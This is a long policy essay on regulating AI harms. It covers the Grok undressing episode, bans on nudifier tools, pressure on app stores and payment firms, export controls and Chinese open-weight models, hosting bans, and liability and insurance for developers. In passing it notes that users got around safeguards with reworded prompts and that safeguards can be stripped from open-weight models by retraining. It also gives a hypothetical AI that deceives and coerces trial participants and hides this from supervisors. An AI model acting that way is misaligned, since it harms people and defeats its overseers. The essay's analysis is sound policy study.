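People on X can give instructions in a public reply to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the end of 2025, many users began replying to women's photographs by telling Grok to undress the women. By early January it was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, including some of children, according to Euronews (2026).

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X. X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January.

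The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the start of April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted in the two weeks or so before 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

The safeguards cannot explain the whole drop in requests, since the peak had ended three days before they began. The restriction to paying users and fading publicity may also have contributed. The drop in images is easier to credit to xAI, because people were still asking for them but mostly no longer getting them. In May, however, Euronews reported that Grok's block applied only in some countries and that users could still get around it with carefully worded prompts.

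Even so, this was probably the largest quick reduction anyone has achieved in this field. It was possible because xAI runs Grok on its own computers and could change it for every user at once. A developer can't do this with a model that users have downloaded to their own computers.

### Banning the tools

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular undressing sites in August 2024. People had visited these sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. By mid-2025 ten of the sites were offline or closed to Californians, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000.

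In 2025 Lakatos and Mantzarlis concluded in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that some sites had shut but the trade as a whole had adapted. They estimated that 18 sites had taken in between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. The range is wide because outsiders must guess how many visitors pay, but even the low figure suggests that a $100,000 settlement is a modest cost for a successful site.

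The UK went further in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Since 29 June 2026, anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a tool for creating fake intimate images has faced up to three years in prison. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for that use, but they do not have to prove what the maker intended. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without consent.

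This test deals with dual-use software better than the British law on hacking tools, which covers suppliers who believed that criminal use was "likely". A site that advertises "undressing" plainly fails the test. The developer of a general image editor would normally pass, and would have a reason to add safeguards. Web hosts are exempt if they act promptly once they learn they are storing such a tool.

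The offence also covers British companies that operate abroad. That could matter, because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that one of the busiest sites was registered both in Belize and at a residential address in Norwich, with terms of service governed by Estonian law. Prosecutors will find it much harder to reach an operator with no British connection.

In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parliament made a separate offence for tools that create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the offence is aimed at models that people have optimised for this purpose. Unlike the offence for other undressing tools, it covers people who merely possess such a model. It was not yet in force in July 2026.

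Safety testers also risked breaking laws against possessing child abuse images if they checked whether a model could produce one. In late 2025 the British government announced that it would let approved AI companies and child safety organisations run these tests, according to Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*.

### The European ban on its first day

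The EU amended its AI Act to ban undressing tools from 2 December 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell AI systems intended for making sexual images of people without their consent, or systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this use. The ban also covers using a system to make such images, but the AI Act generally excludes personal, non-professional use, so private users are still governed by national criminal law. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

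On the day the ban began, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that most of the biggest sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. Mantzarlis and his co-author Benjamin Shultz had tested the ten most popular sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman who does not exist. Eight removed clothing from the picture, and six removed all of it for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard they found was a box for users to tick to confirm they had consent.

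NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten sites were still online and that the exception was governed by Estonian law. This may mean that an operator with legal ties to an EU country had more to fear from the ban.

One day is too short a time to judge a ban. But many British shops stopped selling legal highs before the 2016 drug law took effect, because their owners knew that police could walk in. Most operators of undressing sites evidently didn't expect the police to come. Enforcement had barely started: the Commission was still consulting on guidelines, and Austria's Green party complained in a press release that Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). But the Commission had formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping these tools off their services.

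The demand for safeguards will be hardest to apply to open-weight models. The rules call for measures such as training a model to refuse, screening its images and detecting abuse. Someone who downloads the model can retrain it not to refuse and delete the screening program, and no company is watching for abuse. Before the law passed, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, warned that it could make careful open-source developers liable for what strangers do with their work. Shultz and colleagues, by contrast, urge the EU to make sure its rules cover the misuse of open-weight models.

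In July 2026 xAI sued to block a new law against undressing technology in the American state of Minnesota, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to freedom of speech. Masnick (2026) thinks that society should shun both the apps and Grok's use for this purpose, but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad". New Jersey has so far kept its ban on gun files partly because the challengers never explained what the files expressed. A company whose product makes pictures may find it easier to argue that the product is expressive.

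### Pressure on advertising, app stores and payments

Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 over advertisements for an undressing app on Facebook and Instagram, and promised to crack down on others, but the advertisements continued. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 more between 10 September and late 2025. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* put the total for the year at over 25,000 and found at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. Some led to services that did not deliver the promised images and were apparently scams.

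Advertising may matter less than these counts suggest. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's data on the ten busiest sites, 2.7% of visits came from display advertisements and 3.6% from social media. Search engines accounted for 25%, and more than half of all visits came from people who went straight to the site. Some of those people may first have learned of it from an advertisement, but blocking new advertisements would not stop them from returning.

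App stores had a clearer effect. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress people in photographs. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, though many presumably wanted them for something else. Both stores removed most of the apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many undressing apps in March, but the same searches returned nothing in June.

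Those searches used words such as "undress", so they would have missed ordinary face-swapping or photo-editing apps that people can misuse. Apple and Google removed 43 face-swapping apps after Indicator showed that users could make sexual fakes with them. An app store cannot find such apps by reading their descriptions, so it has to test what each one will do and test it again after every update.

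Payment companies have probably had the most influence over the supply of add-on files. Civitai, a large website for sharing image models, had hosted most of the add-ons depicting real people. In May 2025 its card processor dropped the site over its sexual content. The same week Civitai banned all add-ons of real people, citing pressure from payment companies as well as new laws. But users had saved copies, and by July journalists had found more than 5,000 of the removed files on another model-sharing site. The ban still made such add-ons harder to find and probably discouraged people from making new ones for a large audience.

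Undressing sites have prepared for the loss of card payments. The institute followed the payments on 28 sites and found that a seemingly ordinary card checkout often passed the money through a cryptocurrency business, so the card company might not see what the customer was buying. Some sites also accept a messaging app's own currency, which people can buy through Apple and Google. Unlike the booter vDOS, which lost most of its PayPal customers, sites that hide the switch to cryptocurrency behind a familiar checkout may keep their customers.

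### Has traffic fallen?

Researchers have repeatedly measured visits to undressing sites, but seldom to the same ones:

| Period | Sites counted | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 services | over 24 million visitors | Graphika, cited by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| October 2025 | 10 leading sites | over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 busiest of 181 sites | about 54 million visits a month | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
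| October 2026 | 10 leading sites | over 38 million visits | NewsIreland.EU |

The last two rows do not show a fall of 30%, and the second and fourth do not show a near-quadrupling. Each group of researchers drew up its own list, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also counted face-swapping and video tools. In addition, a person who returns five times in a month counts as one visitor but five visits.

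Indicator made the best comparison, and found that traffic to the leading sites it tracked rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. Meta's lawsuit, Civitai's ban and the first part of the Take It Down Act all date from around the start of that period. Traffic might have grown faster without these measures, but they did not reduce it. Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika, also found in March 2026 that these services were still expanding. The British and European bans on the tools came later, and the figures for October 2026 cover only the first of them.

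### Casual and determined users

A determined user can download a model, follow a guide and make images at home. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says platform rules and pressure on payments largely do not reach this route. No measure described here has closed it, and someone who never shares the images will seldom be prosecuted for making them. The measures do more to hinder someone acting on impulse, who must now look beyond an app store or a reply to Grok. They can still find a website within minutes, since ordinary searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to such tools on the first page.

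Counts of child abuse images mostly reflect the determined group. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them removed, confirmed 426 reports of AI-made material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. It also found 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. More searching and better detection may explain part of the rise, but such a large increase in videos almost certainly reflects better models too. Making these images was a serious crime in Britain throughout both years.

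Casual users probably do much of the harm in schools, where the typical case involves boys with one photograph of a classmate and no technical skill. In a survey by the child safety organisation Thorn, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimates that sexual deepfakes have victimised as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries.

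Both figures measure how common the abuse is, not whether any law has reduced it. Asking teenagers the same questions every year, in places with and without a ban, would be a better test than counting website visits, because one person can visit a site many times without harming anyone new, or harm a classmate after a single visit.

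## Can the companies that host and distribute AI models be made to restrict them?

General-purpose AI models, like undressing apps, reach most of their users through a small number of businesses. In June 2026 the US government was able to take two of the world's strongest models offline in a single day with a letter, because one company ran both. No government can do that to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Pressure on hosts could still greatly reduce ordinary commercial use of such a model, but it would do much less to stop a criminal who has a copy.

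### What each company can see and refuse

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can refuse to do | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight repository, such as Hugging Face | The file, the account that uploaded it and the number of downloads | Store the file | Anything people do with their copies |
| Cloud company that runs the model for customers | Accounts, payments and, if it keeps them, prompts and answers | Run the model, or serve a particular customer | Use on anyone else's machines |
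| Cloud company that only rents out chips | The customer and the amount of computing | Rent out the chips | Which model the customer is running |
| Routing service, such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models | Which model gets each request, and how much text it handles | List the model | Models that customers run themselves |
| Business buyer, such as Airbnb | The job the model does in its own products | Install the model | The origin of a model inside software it bought |

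Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 models that generate text, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). If the site deleted one, developers would lose their usual source, but existing copies would keep working and anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere. After Civitai removed files under pressure from payment companies, people uploaded thousands of them to other sites.

A company that runs a model for its customers can do more, because it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on AI but accepts that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

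A business that wants to avoid Chinese AI models may buy a product built on one without knowing it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### What happened to file sharing

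Since the late 1990s, record and film companies have pressed intermediaries to stop people from sharing copyrighted files. Napster, the first popular service for sharing music, kept a central index of its users' songs. It shut down in 2001 after a court ordered it to block the infringing songs. Grokster and StreamCast then offered programs that searched users' computers without a central index, and said they could not control what people shared.

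The two companies relied on a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that Sony was not liable for illegal copying by buyers of its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Court held unanimously that this defence does not protect a company that promotes its product as a way to infringe copyright. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, and neither had tried to develop a filter. They also sold advertising, so they earned more as people shared more. A similar rule for AI could cover a host that advertised a model for breaking into banks, but it would not cover a general repository like Hugging Face, where most files have ordinary uses.

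In 2006 Zittrain saw no practical effect from the ruling, but later pressure had more effect. In October 2010 a court shut down LimeWire, then the most popular file-sharing program in the United States. At the end of that year, 9% of American internet users were getting music through such programs, down from 16% three years earlier, according to the research firm NPD, though some of the fall may have come before the closure.

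British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy websites. The economists Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang found that blocking The Pirate Bay, a large site, in 2012 did not lead its users to watch more through legal services, apparently because they found other ways to get pirated files. After the courts blocked 19 sites in late 2013, those sites' users increased their use of paid streaming by about 12%. Repeatedly finding a new source takes more effort than getting around a single closure.

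Legal streaming also gave people less reason to look for illegal copies. In Norway, the polling company Ipsos estimated that illegal music copying fell from almost 1.2 billion songs in 2008 to 210 million in 2012, as Spotify and similar services became popular. But pirated files remained available, and MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, counted more than 200 billion visits to piracy sites worldwide in 2024.

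Most businesses that use open-weight models want cheap, capable software, so a good approved model could draw them away from an unapproved one, much as Spotify drew people away from LimeWire. An approved model would not attract someone who wants a model because it lacks safeguards.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Another company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

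The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including its American customers. A company can restrict access only on grounds it can check, and Anthropic had never needed to check nationality.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. By 1 July Commerce had also reversed its decision on Fable 5. That day, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the episode had damaged foreign customers' trust in American AI. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the first letter and advertised it as available across borders. The order may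 explain why Z.ai advertised the model this way, but Z.ai must have trained it well before the order was issued.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. American export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, even within the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it.

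The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a company puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software, where a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

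### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, applied the reasoning behind the June order to open-source models, which nobody can switch off. He told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that he did not see how the government could allow one as capable as Mythos if it took its own reasoning seriously.

Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Americans use them widely. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of the text passing through OpenRouter in late 2024, and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The two figures may not be strictly comparable. OpenRouter mainly serves software developers, who can easily switch to a cheaper model, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use.

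However, OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run a model themselves. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS, Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so this use would not appear in sales figures.

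The White House had been friendly to open-weight models. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States should export rather than ban them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, and Kratsios accused the company of training it by distillation from Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers.

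Late that month Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia opposed blanket bans on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. In a June essay he had also endorsed giving the government power to block unsafe releases. Together, his proposals would allow the release of most open-weight models but block the most dangerous ones.

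Both companies have a stake in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open-weight ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

The problem McGuire had described occurred in September, when an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

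Congress and the administration have so far chosen narrower measures than a ban:

- In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
- By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, notes. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to copy.
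- In November, a new export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
- On 20 November, two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, as Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports.

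The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* suggests that Chinese developers face serious pressure on their access to chips and American models. This pressure may slow their next models, but it does not affect those they have already published. At the end of November, the United States still had no general ban on using Chinese open-weight models.

Adding more developers to the Entity List might not change much for American users. Zhipu is already on the list, yet the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, and someone can download a published model without sending the company anything.

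### Would a ban on hosting work?

A ban could apply to companies alone. Individuals might still download an unapproved model, but no business could host it, sell access to it or build it into a product. A proposal in Just Security would allow a model onto the American market only after testers assessed whether it could help with hacking or biological weapons, or escape human control. The government could withdraw the model later if further tests found a flaw.

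Most commercial use would probably stop, because a company like Airbnb has lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose. While the best models are so large, few individuals could run them without a hosting company, even if they could download them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, about the combined memory of 21 RTX 4090 graphics cards.

Some developers have also made it easier to regulate hosts. The House committee says new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Interconnected, a technology blog, explains that if an American cloud company needs a contract with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3, officials can restrict that contract. Officials have a weaker legal claim over a company that downloads a free model without dealing with its developer.

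Opponents reply that the ban would apply only within the United States. An American could still send prompts to a host in another country, or download the model from a foreign website and rename it. The House committee itself warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it much harder to trace than a Huawei radio on a phone mast. Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace even that kind of Chinese telecoms equipment.

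Smaller models are even harder to contain. A model with 32 billion weights, again at four bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. It fits on a USB stick, downloads in about 21 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and runs on one high-end gaming graphics card. If the best AI became this small, people would no longer need hosts, and a ban on hosting would lose most of its effect.

Critics also expect a ban to damage research and trade. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, though it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Universities and small companies often cannot afford to depend on closed models. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. This objection is strong against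 a ban on American releases but weaker against testing all models by the same standard, because American models that passed would remain available.

A ban on hosting is therefore much more promising as a way to keep American businesses from depending on untested models than as a way to prevent crime. In September and October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks using a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban on hosting would not have applied to a host in another country or to a copy of the model on the attacker's own computer.

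### What American law can reach after publication

The lawyer Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

American export law generally exempts published software, such as free hacking tools. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the law firm Perkins Coie notes that it covered only closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it.

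Sanctions law has a similar gap. It gives the president broad power over dealings with foreign companies but doesn't let him use it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that courts might treat downloading an open-weight model as an exempt transfer of information. Officials have clearer authority over what developers and hosts still need after a model's weights are public, such as chips, data centres and commercial contracts. They can also act before publication if they have power over the developer, as they did with Anthropic in June.

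An American developer ordered not to publish a model's weights might argue that the weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way.

Weights could be treated as speech because researchers publish them for others to study, and because a language model's output is text. A reason not to is that people mostly run the file, as they run a program that makes a printer produce a gun, and almost nobody reads its billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. Under Judge Krause's test in the New Jersey gun-file case, a scientist sharing weights to document an experiment might have a better free-speech claim than a company shipping a product, because the scientist is trying to communicate ideas.

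The Supreme Court set out safeguards for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had a short, fixed time to either approve the film or go to court, where the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected. The panel in *Bernstein* faulted the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards.

A similar system for AI might give an agency 30 days to test a model and then require the agency to persuade a judge that publication would be dangerous. That would prevent an indefinite ban by secret letter. It would also put the burden of proof on the government, which might have to allow publication because its testers had not yet found out what the model could do.

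### China's filing system

China already requires approval before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. The company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the process by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing numbers, so customers and app stores can check whether a service is legal. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

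The system is good evidence that a government can make pre-release review routine for companies that want customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser also use it to argue that an industry can still move fast under such review. But the number of filings shows only how many companies complied. The assessment is also largely about censorship, so a model could pass it and still be very good at breaking into computers. Its technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer, many of them political.

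China's generative AI rules also exempt companies and research institutions that do not offer their models to the public in China. The filing duty applies to services rather than to model weights, and Chinese companies still publish weights that anyone abroad can download.

That may change. The Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on model weights. A Lawfare newsletter predicts that frequent releases of highly capable open-weight models will soon end, because neither government will tolerate them for long. If so, fewer new models would be released publicly, and existing copies would gradually fall behind the frontier, but those copies would remain as dangerous as they are now wherever defences did not improve.

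### Models that nobody publishes

All these measures work only when the owner shares a model or runs it on someone else's computers. If Byrnes is right about the cost of training, a person could one day train a capable model on a few graphics cards, run it at home and never share it. Hugging Face would have no copy to delete, and no cloud company would have an account to close. Chinese law would not require the owner to file anything, and an American ban on hosting would not apply.

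## Could liability make the makers of cheap AI take care?

A developer who trains a model at home and never shares it can avoid every rule on hosting, but anyone the model hurts can still sue. The prospect of paying damages may lead the developer to take precautions without an official having to inspect the model first. This works only if the victim can find the developer and the developer can afford to pay.

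### How liability encourages precautions

Suppose a small company is about to release an AI agent that makes online payments. Without testing, there is a 1% chance that the agent will take $10 million from strangers' accounts, so the expected loss is $100,000. A round of tests costing $30,000 would lower the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $20,000. A second $30,000 round would lower them to 0.1% and $10,000.

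If the company must pay for all the harm, it will add the cost of testing to the damages it expects to pay. The total is $100,000 with no tests, $50,000 with one round and $70,000 with two. The company will therefore run one round, which is also the cheapest choice for society as a whole. The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this total as

x + p(x)h

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm.

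Under strict liability, the company always pays for the harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, so it would run one round of tests and then owe nothing. Both rules lead to the same amount of testing if courts judge reasonable care correctly. But under negligence, the company can ignore the $20,000 of expected harm that remains after testing. If the release is worth $40,000, the company will go ahead because testing costs only $30,000, even though testing and expected harm together come to $50,000.

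Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, since the judge doesn't have to decide how much testing was reasonable. The law professor Gabriel Weil adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence only requires developers to follow established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so he wants developers to have a reason to look for better methods.

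Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

### Lawsuits or safety rules?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability, which applies after harm occurs, with safety regulation, which applies beforehand. It identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever caused the harm can pay, whether anyone will sue, and how much the system costs to run.

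Lawsuits have an advantage over regulation when the people creating a risk understand it better than officials do. A small AI developer knows what data went into the model and what it is for, while officials may not know that the model exists. But a hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model may know little about what it can do, and would have to pay for tests to find out.

Lawsuits also tend to cost less to administer than safety regulation, because courts become involved only after someone suffers harm, whereas a safety agency has to check many developers who will never hurt anyone. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites estimates suggesting that the legal system spends at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. A victim who has lost $500 will rarely sue, so a developer whose model costs 10,000 people $500 each may never appear in court.

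The other two considerations count heavily against relying on lawsuits, because a small developer may be unable to pay and the victim may never identify the developer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that if a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim may not even learn that AI played a part.

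In theory, courts could make up for missed lawsuits by raising the damages. If a victim who suffers harm h sues successfully with probability q, damages of h/q make the expected payment equal to the harm. For example, if a model does $100,000 of harm to each victim and only one in 20 can trace its maker, the court would have to award that victim $2 million. As with fines, the larger award has no effect on a hobbyist who could not pay $100,000.

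*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) finds that it is generally better to use both liability and regulation, because they have different weaknesses. Regulators know too little about the risks, and lawsuits fail when the people responsible are poor or hard to find. Cheap training weakens this argument, because a developer who hides from victims can also hide from inspectors.

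### When the developer cannot pay

A developer with tens of millions of dollars can still be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. But a developer with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, so its expected payment is $5,000.

Now suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $1 million on safety. This would save society an expected $50 million, but it would save the developer only $2,500. The developer's incentive improves as more money becomes available to pay damages, assuming that an insurer can observe the precaution and lower its price to match:

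| Money available to pay damages | Expected payment | Share of the expected harm | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million, the developer's own assets | $5,000 | 0.005% | $2,500 |
| $1 billion, from compulsory insurance | $100,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 |
| $20 billion, from compulsory insurance | $2 million | 2% | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | 100% | $50 million |

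Even with $1 billion of insurance, the expected payment is only a thousandth of the expected harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company, an amount shown in the table. With that much insurance, the developer would only just break even on the safety measure.

If a small developer is worth $50 million, its owners lose that amount whether their model causes $100 million in harm or $1 trillion, so they have no financial reason to prevent the larger disaster rather than the smaller one. A reader of Weil's work suggested that the threat of bankruptcy would be enough to deter developers even if their assets didn't cover the loss, which might be true of a company worth $1 trillion.

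Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each survive a $20 billion claim, but that smaller AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. No company could pay for a disaster on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Friedman, 2025, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*). Cheap training makes this problem worse because it lets people with very few assets create risks that only a large company could once create.

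### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe, when one of their systems causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. When courts add punitive damages to a victim's compensation, it is usually to punish very bad behaviour. Weil would use them to charge developers for the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial uses deception and coercion to recruit participants and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Dividing that loss among the 100 victims would give each a further $20 million in punitive damages.

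This would require large changes in American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, whereas the judge in WhatsApp's case against NSO cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation could change these rules.

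A jury might also struggle to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.002% risk, although the difference would change the punitive award from $2 billion to $20 million. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and with less information, because they must act before anything has gone wrong. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the jury's estimate reliable.

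The scheme also depends on near misses being reasonably common. If only one in ten deployments this risky led to a smaller accident and a lawsuit, the award would have to rise to $20 billion to have the same effect. Developers might also learn to prevent small failures without reducing the risk of a large one. Weil accepts both points in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal. To address the second, he proposes basing punitive damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

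Punitive damages do little when the developer is poor. A company with $50 million would have $40 million left after compensating the trial's victims, or 2% of the $2 billion it owed. Insurance might not make up the difference, since some American states forbid insurers to cover punitive damages. Victims have nobody to sue if the developer is anonymous, and they need a foreign court to enforce the judgment if it is abroad. Weil suggests a treaty to enforce such judgments, especially between the United States and China, but doubts that it is feasible.

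### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not proceed if no insurer would offer a policy it could afford and investors would not put up the money instead. A government has to make insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof developer gains little from buying it. In the earlier example, if the risk is annual, the fair price of $1 billion in cover is $100,000 a year, while the developer's own expected loss without insurance is $5,000 a year.

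Insurers can encourage care by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, or refusing to cover careless ones. They may also judge the risk more soberly than developers do. Trout argues that the people who build the most advanced AI are likely to be those who most underestimate its dangers, since more cautious rivals hold back. But he writes that insurers will never replace the police, because insurance covers accidents, and someone who deliberately uses a model to attack people cannot buy cover for it.

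Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance works. Trout cites research by the economist Judson Boomhower on oil and gas drilling, where an insurance requirement improved environmental outcomes. However, a regulator can find an oil well and check whether its operator is insured, while a person training AI at home could go without a policy without being noticed. Roughly one American driver in seven is uninsured, even though cars have number plates and police can stop them.

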